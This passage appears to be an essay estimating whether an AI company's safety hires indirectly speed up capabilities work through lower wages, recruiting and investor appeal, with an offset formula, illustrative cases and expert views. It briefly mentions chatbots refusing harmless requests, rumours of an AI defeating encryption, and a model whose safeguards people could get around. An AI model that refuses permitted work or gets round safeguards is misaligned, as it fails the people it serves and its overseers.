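### Pay at greener firms

In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) looked for a wage discount in ordinary careers. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 industries seemed, and counted the top fifth as sustainable. They then compared wages in Swedish private-sector records from 2001 to 2017. They mostly studied men, because Sweden's military enlistment tests measured men's ability.

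Workers in the sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupations elsewhere. Among people who had worked in both kinds of industry, the gap was about 5%. Within a single industry, workers at the firms with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than their peers. These workers did not work shorter hours, and later pay growth did not make up the difference.

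Krueger and colleagues also found that firms paid more in years when bad news damaged their social or environmental reputation. This result is closer to the question about AI companies because it follows a change in reputation at the same firm. The cause is still uncertain, since a scandal might come in a year of rapid growth, when the firm would be raising pay anyway.

By contrast, Godøy and Isaksen found in *A green wage premium?* that green firms pay more than other firms on average, though the premium at high-carbon firms is about twice as large. They think innovative green firms with high revenues share some gains with their staff. Frontier AI companies also have rising revenues and pay extremely well. An engineer could be giving up money to work at one of them and still earn far more than in most other jobs, so high pay at Anthropic doesn't rule out a wage discount.

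Economists face a similar problem when they study scientists' pay. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, explains why firms that let researchers choose and publish their own work might pay either less or more. Scientists may accept lower pay because they enjoy the freedom, but this freedom may also give the firm earlier access to useful discoveries, and the firm may share the profits with them. Burbano cites Stern as evidence that employers can pay less by catering to scientists' tastes.

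*The Price of Silence* shows how widely those tastes vary. In a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some would give up publishing for nothing, while others wanted much higher pay. More able scientists asked for larger raises. The desire to publish could lower the pay of safety researchers in particular, since AI companies publish safety findings more readily than research that improves their best models. Part of any pay cut safety researchers accept may therefore reflect the freedom to publish rather than approval of the company.

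People also vary in how much they care about an employer's conduct. *ESG Is The Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in Brazil in which job seekers from different social backgrounds differed more in how much they valued a firm's environmental and social practices than in how much they valued any other benefit besides pay. Highly educated, white and politically liberal people valued these practices most. AI researchers are highly educated, so they may care more about an employer's conduct than the average worker does.

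### What a discount would save

Suppose a capabilities researcher could earn $2 million a year at a company with no safety reputation, but would accept 4% less at a company with a good one. The second company saves $80,000 a year. If it employs 1,000 such researchers at the same discount, it saves $80 million a year. That would pay for about 18 hours of computing at the rate Anthropic was spending in the summer of 2026.

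If 200 safety researchers had earned the company this reputation, each would have saved it $400,000 on average, more than the $300,000 that the recruit in the earlier invented example saved by costing less. But the next hire would save much less. If one more safety researcher increased the discount from 4% to 4.001%, the company would save $20,000, or about what it spends on 16 seconds of computing. How the company sets its budgets would determine whether even that went to capabilities work.

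A company can also keep pay the same and use its reputation to attract more or better applicants, as the data-entry firm did. It can't get the full benefit both ways, because cutting pay until the extra applicants disappear would save the $80 million but add no engineers. A company with more cash than it can usefully spend would probably prefer the engineers. Engineers who joined because of its safety reputation might then argue for caution from inside.

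### Offers worth millions

A Mechanical Turk worker gives up about 2 cents to favour a generous employer. A researcher who turns down $10 million a year for an offer 5% lower gives up $500,000 a year. Unlike 2 cents, that is enough money that someone who worries about AI could take the higher offer and donate the difference to an independent safety group, which might do more good than working for the more careful company.

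High pay could also make people more willing to act on their principles. Someone who already has several million dollars may hardly notice another $500,000, whereas a student with rent to pay can't turn down money as easily. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because no job in them paid more than a few hundred dollars.

The experiments may understate the effect in another way. Giving to charity has little to do with interpreting an image, so a worker who disliked the employer's record could still regard the task as harmless. But a capabilities researcher who fears AI may think their own work could contribute to a disaster, so the employer's attitude to safety could decide whether they would accept the job at all, whatever the salary. Perhaps only a minority feel this strongly, but a 4% average discount would not reflect them, because they would never work for a company they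 distrusted.

Competition between frontier companies probably weakens the effect. In each experiment, one employer described its good works, and applicants heard nothing comparable from other employers. An engineer choosing between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will hear about safety from all three and must decide which to believe. Differences in their reputations may then affect which company the engineer chooses much less than having a safety team affects whether the engineer works on frontier AI at all.

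A company could measure the effect of a single hire by adapting the data-entry experiment. After hiring a well-known safety researcher, it could mention the hire in a random half of its recruiting emails to capabilities engineers and compare how many in each group replied, accepted offers and asked for more money. The effect of an ordinary safety hire would probably be too small to detect, even with thousands of emails.

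## Safety reputation, investors and customers

In the earlier example, a safety reputation that lowered engineers' pay by 4% saved a company $80 million a year. A reputation that appealed to investors could bring in far more. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If 5% of that came from buyers' belief that the company is careful, the belief brought in about $4 billion, enough to pay for roughly five weeks of computing at Anthropic's summer rate.

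It is hard to tell whether investors paid extra for a company's safety reputation. They might do so if businesses prefer the supplier they trust most, because investors want a share of that revenue. They might also value safety itself, because they fear a catastrophe or expect a careful company to have fewer scandals and lawsuits. Or they might pay only for growth, in which case a safety team brings in no capital.

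### Backers who feared AI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI says its nonprofit received about $130 million in donations in total, so the grant was nearly a quarter of that.

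Individual safety researchers may have helped bring this money in. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two people at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. But a funder can seek influence over a company without thinking the company is already careful, and might even prefer to fund one it worries about.

Fear of AI also motivated some of Anthropic's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of research on human extinction, led its first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and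 count AI among the gravest dangers.

Tallinn's concern for safety helped pay for another company to build AI systems, which is close to what critics of safety hiring fear. In a 2023 interview, Tallinn welcomed Anthropic's focus on safety but said that the company also meant proliferation, and doubted whether anyone should be building such systems.

Even these backers had ordinary reasons to invest. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) describes the company as one big bet on that finding. It also points out that one famous early investor held obscure cryptocurrencies, so a taste for long shots may explain some of the early investment.

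A reputation for caution may have discouraged other investors. Hobart, who writes about business and finance, was slow to take Anthropic seriously because a company more cautious and less commercial than OpenAI sounded like a joke to him.

Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million, about 0.5% of the $141 billion it had raised by October 2026. They mattered more than that share suggests, since without early money there might have been no company for later investors to buy into. But the early investors were backing a group of founders and a plan. A safety researcher who joins today can't have the same effect, because Anthropic no longer depends on investors willing to back an unproven company.

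Later investors were more obviously commercial. When Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, praised the company's team and models, and Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's data centres and chips.

### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024, a month after resigning from OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build nothing else until it had built a safe system far more capable than people. In September, when it had about ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. The sixfold rise can't have come from customers or revenue, because the company had no product.

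Its investors, including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, may not have been paying for safety either. An investor who cared only about profit could have been attracted by Sutskever's role in several of the most important advances in modern AI, and by the company's stated plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

Thinking Machines Lab is a rough comparison for Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started it without putting safety in the name, and in July 2025 it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing a product. A famous founder could evidently raise billions without making safety the main promise. Safe Superintelligence's higher valuation might reflect its name, but Sutskever's scientific record seems to explain it at least as well.

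The company is also poor evidence about hiring, because its founders promised safety from the first day, before it had a safety team whose size investors could judge.

### OpenAI after the departures

OpenAI lost many safety researchers in 2024 but kept raising money at higher valuations, which suggests that investors don't care a lot about safety. Early that year, a sale of employees' shares valued it at more than $80 billion. In October, five months after Sutskever and Leike resigned, it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. A round announced in March 2025 valued it at $300 billion, and another sale of employees' shares that October valued it at $500 billion.

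OpenAI's value might have risen faster if the researchers had stayed. One way to look for a hidden penalty is to compare what investors paid per dollar of revenue at OpenAI and at Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic announced a valuation of $183 billion and said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. OpenAI's finance chief said its revenue had passed $1 billion a month in July. Investors were paying up to $37 per dollar of Anthropic's yearly revenue and about $42 per dollar of OpenAI's.

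Anthropic's revenue was growing faster than OpenAI's, which would normally lead investors to value each dollar of it more highly. If Anthropic's safety reputation added a premium, something else offset it, possibly OpenAI's huge number of free users, since investors could hope to make money from them later.

Investors have also funded growth at Elon Musk's xAI, a company with hardly any safety staff. It announced in January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion.

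### Safety as a selling point

Michael Dempsey, a venture capitalist, argued in early 2026 that safety had lost its commercial appeal. In Dempsey's account, people who cared about safety had bet that customers, regulators and investors would reward careful companies, but faster companies captured the market and users objected to chatbots that lectured them. Safety teams came to look like a burden because they slowed releases to prevent harms that nobody could yet prove. Dempsey expected stock-market listings to increase the pressure on these teams, because public shareholders would want a company's best models used for products.

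One reader complained that Dempsey used "safety" for several different things, which matters here because customers value them differently. People dislike a chatbot that refuses harmless requests, but a business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has good reason to pay for one that won't leak the information in them. Dempsey accepts some of this, and blames the safety movement for failing to sell safety to businesses as a premium feature. Dempsey proposes building safety into certification, service guarantees and insurance, so that it lasts when managers lose interest.

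Anthropic already uses safety as a selling point. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has argued publicly that businesses want safe AI and that the market will reward it. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, called safety central to the company's brand and said that a failure could damage businesses' trust. Anthropic depends heavily on that trust, since businesses supplied about 80% of its revenue and more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook (2026).

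None of this shows that Anthropic won the contracts because of its safety reputation. Hobart credits the company's growth to programmers, who adopted its coding tool in large numbers from the end of 2025. The heaviest business users of the tool spend about 20 times as much as business customers who don't use it. Anthropic's revenue rose by 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 144% in the second, when it reached $11.6 billion. Its safety reputation was several years old by then, so it can't easily explain why sales rose so quickly when they did. It may still have helped cautious companies choose Anthropic once they had decided to buy a coding tool.

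Investors seem to have paid more attention to sales than to safety. PitchBook scored Anthropic on revenue quality, capital efficiency, computing independence, governance, and ability to hold off competitors. Revenue quality had the largest weight, at 25%. Safety had no score of its own, though it could have affected the scores for governance or for holding off competitors.

### What Anthropic told shareholders

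Ordinary shareholders have little power under the legal structure that Anthropic presents as consistent with its commitment to safety. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors. On most other matters, a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not one devoted to AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also found that the filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and is written to make the company sound normal. If Anthropic's managers had thought such sacrifices would attract investors, they would presumably have advertised them more.

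The filing also describes safety as a source of political trouble. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company listed investigations, selective enforcement of rules and worse treatment in government contracts among the possible consequences of its public positions. The company also mentioned visa decisions for its staff, so a stance that appeals to engineers could make some of them harder to hire. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is weak evidence of how likely the harm is.

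A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared Anthropic unsafe days before its shares began trading, but investors were not deterred. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range it had expected, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed 17% higher even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Buyers may have disbelieved the accusation or thought that it didn't affect profits.

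A better test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, so the delay probably surprised some shareholders. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mainly from teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher.

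On Dempsey's argument, the share price should have fallen. The rise could mean that investors valued the extra care, but rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption. Those rumours may have convinced investors that its models were further ahead than they had thought. Anthropic's willingness to wait six weeks may also have made it look confident of its lead. One morning's trading in a newly listed share is too little evidence to tell these explanations apart.

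### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the military over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance began in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Department of War to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms, but the company refused on the 26th.

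On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, meaning its use could endanger the Pentagon's systems. Officials then ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Goldman (2026) reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* that OpenAI, meanwhile, had announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

The direct loss was small. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of the company's annualized revenue of $19 billion by early March. The company was more exposed to the reaction of other customers. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

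The cases were still unresolved in November. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it. In September an appeals panel upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

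Some customers may have liked the refusal. Goldman reported on 5 March that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, had grown by 36% in two weeks. At that quarter's average pace, it would have grown by about 14%. But Anthropic had also released new models in February, and Goldman attributes the company's rapid growth partly to demand for coding. The figures don't show how many customers came because of the dispute.

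The dispute may have been better for recruiting than for raising money. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with engineers but complicated its plans to sell shares. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) had said that Anthropic's support for regulation might help it recruit safety-minded researchers but wouldn't make it more popular in Washington.

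Critics who say that safety work brings in money rarely subtract these costs. But hiring another safety researcher would have added little to them, because Anthropic's executives chose the contract terms and decided to defend them, and they could have done the same with a much smaller alignment team.

### What current safety staff add

The early funding is good evidence that some investors value safety itself, since several of them had spent years trying to reduce the risk from AI. The later, much larger sums fit better with investors paying for growth. Customers' trust may have contributed to that growth, but there are no figures that separate its effect from that of the appeal of Anthropic's coding tools.

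Comparing a few companies can't show whether a reputation for safety attracts investors. The companies differ in founders, products and timing as well as attention to safety, and nearly all became more valuable during the same boom. The comparison also leaves out safety-focused start-ups that failed to raise money, because hardly anyone has heard of them. If ten founders promised safety and only two found investors, looking only at those two would make the promise seem much more persuasive than it was.

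Even if safety explained a large part of Anthropic's value, much of that effect could come from its founding story and legal structure, which a new researcher doesn't change. Current staff affect investors mainly through the company's products. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model after the company dismissed concerns that people could get around its safeguards. Semafor noted that selling shares is hard when a key product is off the market. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected the government to step in, and that it would do so again.

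A researcher who had made those safeguards harder to defeat might have protected a lot of revenue. Investors would have benefited from the quality of the work, whether or not they knew who had done it. Research on dangers that don't yet affect products would have benefited them much less, unless it led to better safeguards.

Investors appear to take little notice of who joins or leaves the safety team. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the share sale, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. The shares still rose 17% that day. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers could check how its share price moves when well-known safety staff arrive or resign. But a 1% move changes the company's value by about $15 billion, so ordinary daily movements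 would hide the effect of almost any single hire.

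## Estimating how much of a researcher's direct value is offset

A safety hire might save a company money, attract an engineer or impress an investor, and these effects come in different units. One way to compare them is to convert each into capabilities researcher-years, where one researcher-year is a year's work by a typical capabilities researcher at the company. The offset is then:

offset = h × (m + r + i)

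For each year the safety researcher works there, the company gains m capabilities researcher-years from freed money and staff, r from recruiting and i from investment. The last input, h, is the harm done by one capabilities researcher-year divided by the direct value of one safety researcher-year. If h is 0.5, two extra years of capabilities work cancel the direct value of one year of safety work.

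*Dual-useness is a ratio* argues for judging alignment research in a similar way. Most practical alignment techniques both bring powerful AI closer and improve the chance that it goes well, so labelling a technique "safety" or "capabilities" hides how much it does of each. The research's own effect on capabilities is additional to m, r and i, so someone whose findings would make models more useful should add it to the offset.

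Every input has to compare the researcher with the replacement hire. If the researcher would remove ten units of risk and the replacement would remove eight, the researcher's direct value is two units. If the replacement would attract 80% as many recruits as the researcher, only the other 20% count toward the offset. Counting all the recruits but only two units of benefit would make the estimated offset five times too large.

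### Freed staff, freed money and investment

Most of m probably comes from keeping engineers on capabilities rather than from saving money. In the earlier estimate for Anthropic, $300,000 worth of extra chips sped up research about an eightieth as much as keeping one engineer on capabilities, so saving $300,000 adds about 0.01 to m. A 10% chance that the company would otherwise have moved a capabilities engineer into the safety post adds 0.10.

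The average per safety researcher would overstate i, which depends on what the next hire adds. If investors' belief in Anthropic's caution brought in $4 billion when it sold shares, and the company had 200 safety staff, the average would be $20 million each. Spending that on chips would speed up research about as much as 0.8 of a capabilities researcher-year. But the staff would have built this reputation over several years, Anthropic already had plenty of cash, and investors seem to take little notice of individual safety researchers. If the next hire added a fortieth of the average, i would be 0.02.

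### How many recruits one more hire attracts

Suppose a company hires 1,000 capabilities researchers a year and employs 200 safety staff. If 5% of the recruits come because of the reputation those staff have given it, the company gains 50 researchers a year, or 0.25 per safety employee. The 5% is invented, but even if every recruit came because of the safety team, the average would be five a year per safety employee.

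Many of the 50 would otherwise have built models for a rival. If only a quarter come from somewhere other than a rival, perhaps from universities or other industries, the industry gains 12.5 people a year, or about 0.06 for each safety employee. That is the starting figure for someone who worries about the speed of the whole industry, and 0.25 is the one for someone who worries about this company in particular.

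The industry figure could be somewhat higher, because a rival that loses an engineer will try to hire a replacement. If rivals replaced half of the 37.5 people they lost with outsiders who would not otherwise have worked on frontier AI, the addition to the industry would rise to about 0.16 per safety employee.

The researcher-years added equal the number of recruits multiplied by the extra years each spends on capabilities work. A recruit who stays four years and would otherwise never have worked on frontier AI adds four researcher-years, while one who would have joined a year later anyway adds one. At four years each, 0.0625 recruits (the unrounded figure) add 0.25 researcher-years.

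This is still an average over the whole safety team, and the next hire probably adds less. Suppose that each doubling of the team, starting from one person, attracts the same number of extra recruits. A team of 200 has doubled about 7.6 times, so each doubling brought in about 6.5 of the 50 recruits. Adding one more person is less than a hundredth of a doubling and brings in about 0.05 of a recruit, which reduces r from the average of 0.25 to about 0.05.

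The next hire may add even less than this, or nothing if the replacement would have reassured engineers just as well. A famous researcher could add more, but could also do more damage by resigning in protest, which might put off more engineers than the researcher had attracted.

### Does research on extreme risks earn goodwill?

The recruiting effect may also depend on what the researcher studies. One commenter on the online forum LessWrong thought people who study extreme risks needn't worry much about safetywashing, because companies have easier ways to win goodwill. Most people find human extinction a strange subject, and research on it impresses few who don't already take it seriously. The commenter thought people working on more familiar safety problems, or on sharing the benefits of AI, had more reason to worry.

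Another commenter replied that the people who take extreme risks seriously have some influence and include good machine learning researchers. A company that wants to hire them gains by appearing to care about the same risks.

Both could be right about different audiences. Research on extinction risk may do little to attract investors but impress engineers who read LessWrong. A researcher who studies whether models might deceive their developers may therefore have a lower i and a higher r than one who works to stop chatbots from leaking customers' data.

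The value of r depends heavily on the share of capabilities recruits who follow the debate about extreme risks. If one in ten follows it, and half of those would refuse to join a company that ignored those risks, the company gets the 5% in the example. If only one in a hundred follows it, the figure is 0.5%, and r falls by nine-tenths.

Even people in this pool may pay more attention to their friends and advisers than to a company's safety team. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 25% mentioned a university group and 20% mentioned 80,000 Hours. No AI company's safety team appears among the common answers. However, some respondents were recruited through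 organisations that try to influence careers, and probably few respondents were typical capabilities researchers.

A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked whether 80,000 Hours gives AI companies a "halo effect" by recommending jobs there. 80,000 Hours does advise people who worry about catastrophe to prefer companies that acknowledge the danger and have teams working on it. A company with no such team could lose that endorsement and therefore some recruits, but a company with 200 safety staff would be very unlikely to lose it by having one fewer.

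### Two illustrative cases

In the low case, there is a 10% chance that the company would otherwise have moved a capabilities engineer into the post, so m is 0.10. r is 0.05, counting only recruits who don't come from rival companies and assuming that the next safety hire attracts a fifth as many as the average safety hire. With i at 0.02 and h at 0.3, the offset is about 5%.

The high case uses much less favourable guesses. The chance of moving an engineer is 30%, so m is 0.3. Recruits from rivals count in full, and the next hire attracts half the average, so r is 0.5. The next hire also brings in a quarter of the average investment, making i 0.2. If a year of capabilities work does as much harm as a year of safety work does good, h is 1 and the offset is 100%.

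The table changes one input at a time from the low value to the high one.

| Case | m | r | i | h | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 5% |
| Higher m | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Higher i | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 11% |
| Higher h | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 17% |
| Higher r | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 19% |
| High case | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 100% |

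Recruiting makes the largest difference here because the two guesses for r are the furthest apart, and an extra 0.1 in m, r or i has the same effect on the offset. Doubling h doubles the offset whatever the other inputs are, and estimates of h vary greatly.

The hire is neutral when h equals 1 ÷ (m + r + i). With the low case's values for m, r and i, that h is about 5.9, so a year of capabilities work would have to do almost six times as much harm as the safety researcher does good. With the high case's values, it is 1.

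Even a candidate with an offset of 5% might do more good elsewhere. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many marginal hires at safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would achieve more by founding or joining groups that bring new people into the field. Persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on safety roughly doubles a researcher's lifetime contribution. The argument comes from someone whose job is to fund such groups, and it depends on how many friends a researcher can persuade. But it is a reason to compare the job with the candidate's best alternative as well as with doing nothing.

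### The dispute over h

MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, has published one of the few numerical comparisons. In 2023, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* valued one more typical participant working on safety as much as five to ten more typical capabilities researchers. If this compares benefit with harm, h is between 0.1 and 0.2. MATS's reasons were that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which it considered pointless, and that safety research had more easy problems left. Someone at MATS later thought the number was closer to 100, which would make h about 0.01, though they still considered ten reasonable.

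If h is between 0.01 and 0.2, the offset is 0.2% to 3% with the low case's other inputs and 1% to 20% with the high case's. These values may be too low for a frontier company, whose recruits are more likely than typical capabilities researchers to work on its most powerful models. MATS was also answering critics who said it trained people who ended up advancing capabilities, so it had a reason to play down the harm.

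A simple model helps to explain why estimates differ so much. Suppose the industry has 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and that 1% more people speeds up either kind of work by the same percentage. One more person then makes ten times as much proportional difference to safety as to capabilities:

h = (safety researchers ÷ capabilities researchers) × B

Here B is the harm of advancing capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of advancing safety by a month. With these headcounts, h is 0.1 × B, so it is 0.3 if B is 3 and 1 if B is 10. If only 5,000 of the capabilities researchers bring dangerous AI closer, each of those 5,000 matters twice as much, and h reaches 1 when B is 5.

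80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gives some idea of how much experts disagree about B. In 2022 the organisation asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. None gave a value for h, but one said their advice would probably change if they were confident that advancing capabilities was extremely bad, especially if they thought a month of capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good.

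Another expert explained why B might be high. Some problems need many years of work in sequence, so adding researchers doesn't help much. For example, a problem might take 20 years to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI as capable as people at most kinds of thinking, or 10 years afterwards. If humanity could survive only five years after inventing AGI, it could solve half the problem in that time, but the other half would need ten years of work beforehand. If AGI arrived a month sooner, researchers would lose a month of that earlier work and could not make it up.

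An equally pessimistic expert thought nobody had a plan for stopping AGI from destroying the world, and particularly objected to publishing capabilities advances and to making AI companies look so profitable that other people start them. On this view, a safety reputation that attracts investors could also do harm by encouraging competitors, so i would understate the damage.

The most detailed case for a low h started from the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One more capabilities researcher would increase their number by only about 1/6,000. But one safety researcher is also a small part of a field, so that fraction doesn't settle the question. The argument depends more on the expert's belief that speeding up AI now does little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being in a better position near the critical period, when the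 most dangerous systems arrive.

That belief was easier to hold in 2022, before Claude led any of Anthropic's research. If the critical period is now close, the same reasoning implies that losing a month is worse now than it was then. A single human researcher may also matter less as AI does more of the work, which would move h in the opposite direction.

Experts also disagreed about how much one person contributes. One thought that an engineer's marginal effect is usually small and easy to outweigh, for example by helping an organisation do better safety research. Another thought that talent is extremely concentrated and that top researchers account for a large share of progress by themselves. If a top researcher does as much as 50 typical ones, attracting that person adds as many researcher-years as attracting 50 typical researchers who stay equally long. A company's average number of recruits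 would then be a poor guide to r.

The harm also depends on what the recruit does. One expert worried most about work that makes it more efficient to train large models with a broad understanding of the world, and much less about applying machine learning to a practical problem. The same expert thought that spending more on large models now might slow the growth in spending when AGI is close, giving people more time to study nearly dangerous systems. If that later slowdown cancelled half of today's acceleration, B would fall by about half.

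80,000 Hours chose experts it knew had a range of views, so the number on each side is weak evidence of who is right. Averaging their answers would also hide why some values of h are so high. Someone can reach a high h by thinking that capabilities researchers do great harm or, like Ellen, by thinking that safety researchers do so little good that even a tiny harm is large by comparison.

### Effects that run the other way

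A safety hire can also slow capabilities work. Suppose the company creates an extra post and funds it from the capabilities budget. The researcher's pay is $1 million a year, and their computing adds roughly $4 million, based on the earlier estimate. If capabilities teams would have spent all $5 million on chips, losing that money slows their research about as much as losing a fifth of a researcher would. That makes m about −0.2. With r, i and h as in the low case, the offset is about −4%, so the indirect effects add slightly to the researcher's direct value.

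Recruits who care about safety may also press managers to be more careful. Redwood Research describes this as a negotiation in which employees can threaten to quit and the company makes concessions up to some overall limit. The concessions do the most good when safety-minded staff choose them. Employees can also check whether the company keeps its promises. If the pressure comes from employees who haven't thought much about AI risk, managers may choose whatever concessions calm them most easily.

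Capabilities engineers attracted by a company's safety reputation are among the most likely to apply such pressure. In the earlier model of a company with 1,000 researchers, one extra researcher speeds up a year's work by almost five hours, and fifty speed it up by about ten days. If those fifty persuaded managers to halt capabilities work for ten days a year, they would cancel out their own contribution. Delaying one model's release by ten days wouldn't be enough, because research on the next model would continue.

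A commenter on *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* thought that colleagues might take an engineer's warnings more seriously than a safety specialist's, because they expect a safety specialist to worry. Engineers may also see more of the capabilities work and so have more chances to object. Ellen was sceptical and asked when these employees would resist if they weren't already doing so.

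Staff pressure can be powerful without making a company safer, as OpenAI's history shows. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of dishonesty. 80,000 Hours recounts that Altman regained control after employees threatened to leave, and then replaced the board. The resignations of the Superalignment team's leaders the following spring had far less effect, probably because managers had much more to lose if employees left en masse than if a few safety researchers did.

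People's views may also change after they join. One expert in 80,000 Hours' survey had noticed that staff at companies building advanced AI tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected this was partly due to wishful thinking and social pressure. Another could imagine someone joining to learn skills, making friends with AI researchers and eventually dismissing the danger without hearing a convincing argument. If that is common, safety-minded recruits will push less for safety over time while their capabilities work continues.

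Assuming that the company's success reduces risk could reverse the estimate more than any other assumption. If it does, h is negative, and money, recruits and investment all add to the researcher's direct value. 80,000 Hours thinks a responsible leading company could set an example, share safety findings and use early AI systems to help with safety research. It believes Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to keep building more powerful models influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

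A candidate who isn't sure about h can average the possibilities. If there is a 70% chance that h is 0.3 and a 30% chance that faster progress at this company does an equal amount of good, making h −0.3, the average is 0.12. The low case's offset then falls from 5% to 2%. Recruiting from a less careful rival could then be a benefit too, even though the industry gains no researchers.

This argument can't justify helping every company, because they can't all be the one that ought to lead. One expert in the survey called people who act on it "extremely irresponsible". Candidates also have an incentive to believe it about whichever company has offered them a job.

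### Questions to ask an employer

80,000 Hours points out that a company's employees are likely to believe in its decisions, since that is partly why they work there. A candidate will therefore learn more by asking for figures and examples than by asking whether the company cares about safety, and should also ask former employees the same questions.

- What will happen to the post if the candidate declines? If the company would hire someone similar, r and i are probably close to zero. If it would move an engineer from capabilities, m could be close to 1. If it would leave the post empty, m is probably negative.

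- Does the safety team control its own money and chips? The candidate could ask who keeps the saving when a researcher costs less than expected, and whether the team received all the computing power that managers promised it last year.

- How many capabilities recruits mentioned safety when they accepted an offer, and how many people mentioned it when they refused one? To estimate r, the candidate also needs to know how many came from rivals and how long such recruits usually stay.

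- Will the company use the researcher's name to recruit engineers or attract investors? A well-known researcher could ask it not to, which would lower both r and i.

- When did a safety finding or an objection from staff last delay a release or stop a training run? It is also worth asking whether the people who objected still work there.

- Can managers assign the researcher to other work? If they can move a fifth of the researcher's time to products, the company gains 0.2 capabilities researcher-years directly. That is more than m, r and i combined in the low case.

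- What may the researcher say in public, both during the job and afterwards? Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Someone bound by such an agreement can't easily correct a safety reputation they helped to create.

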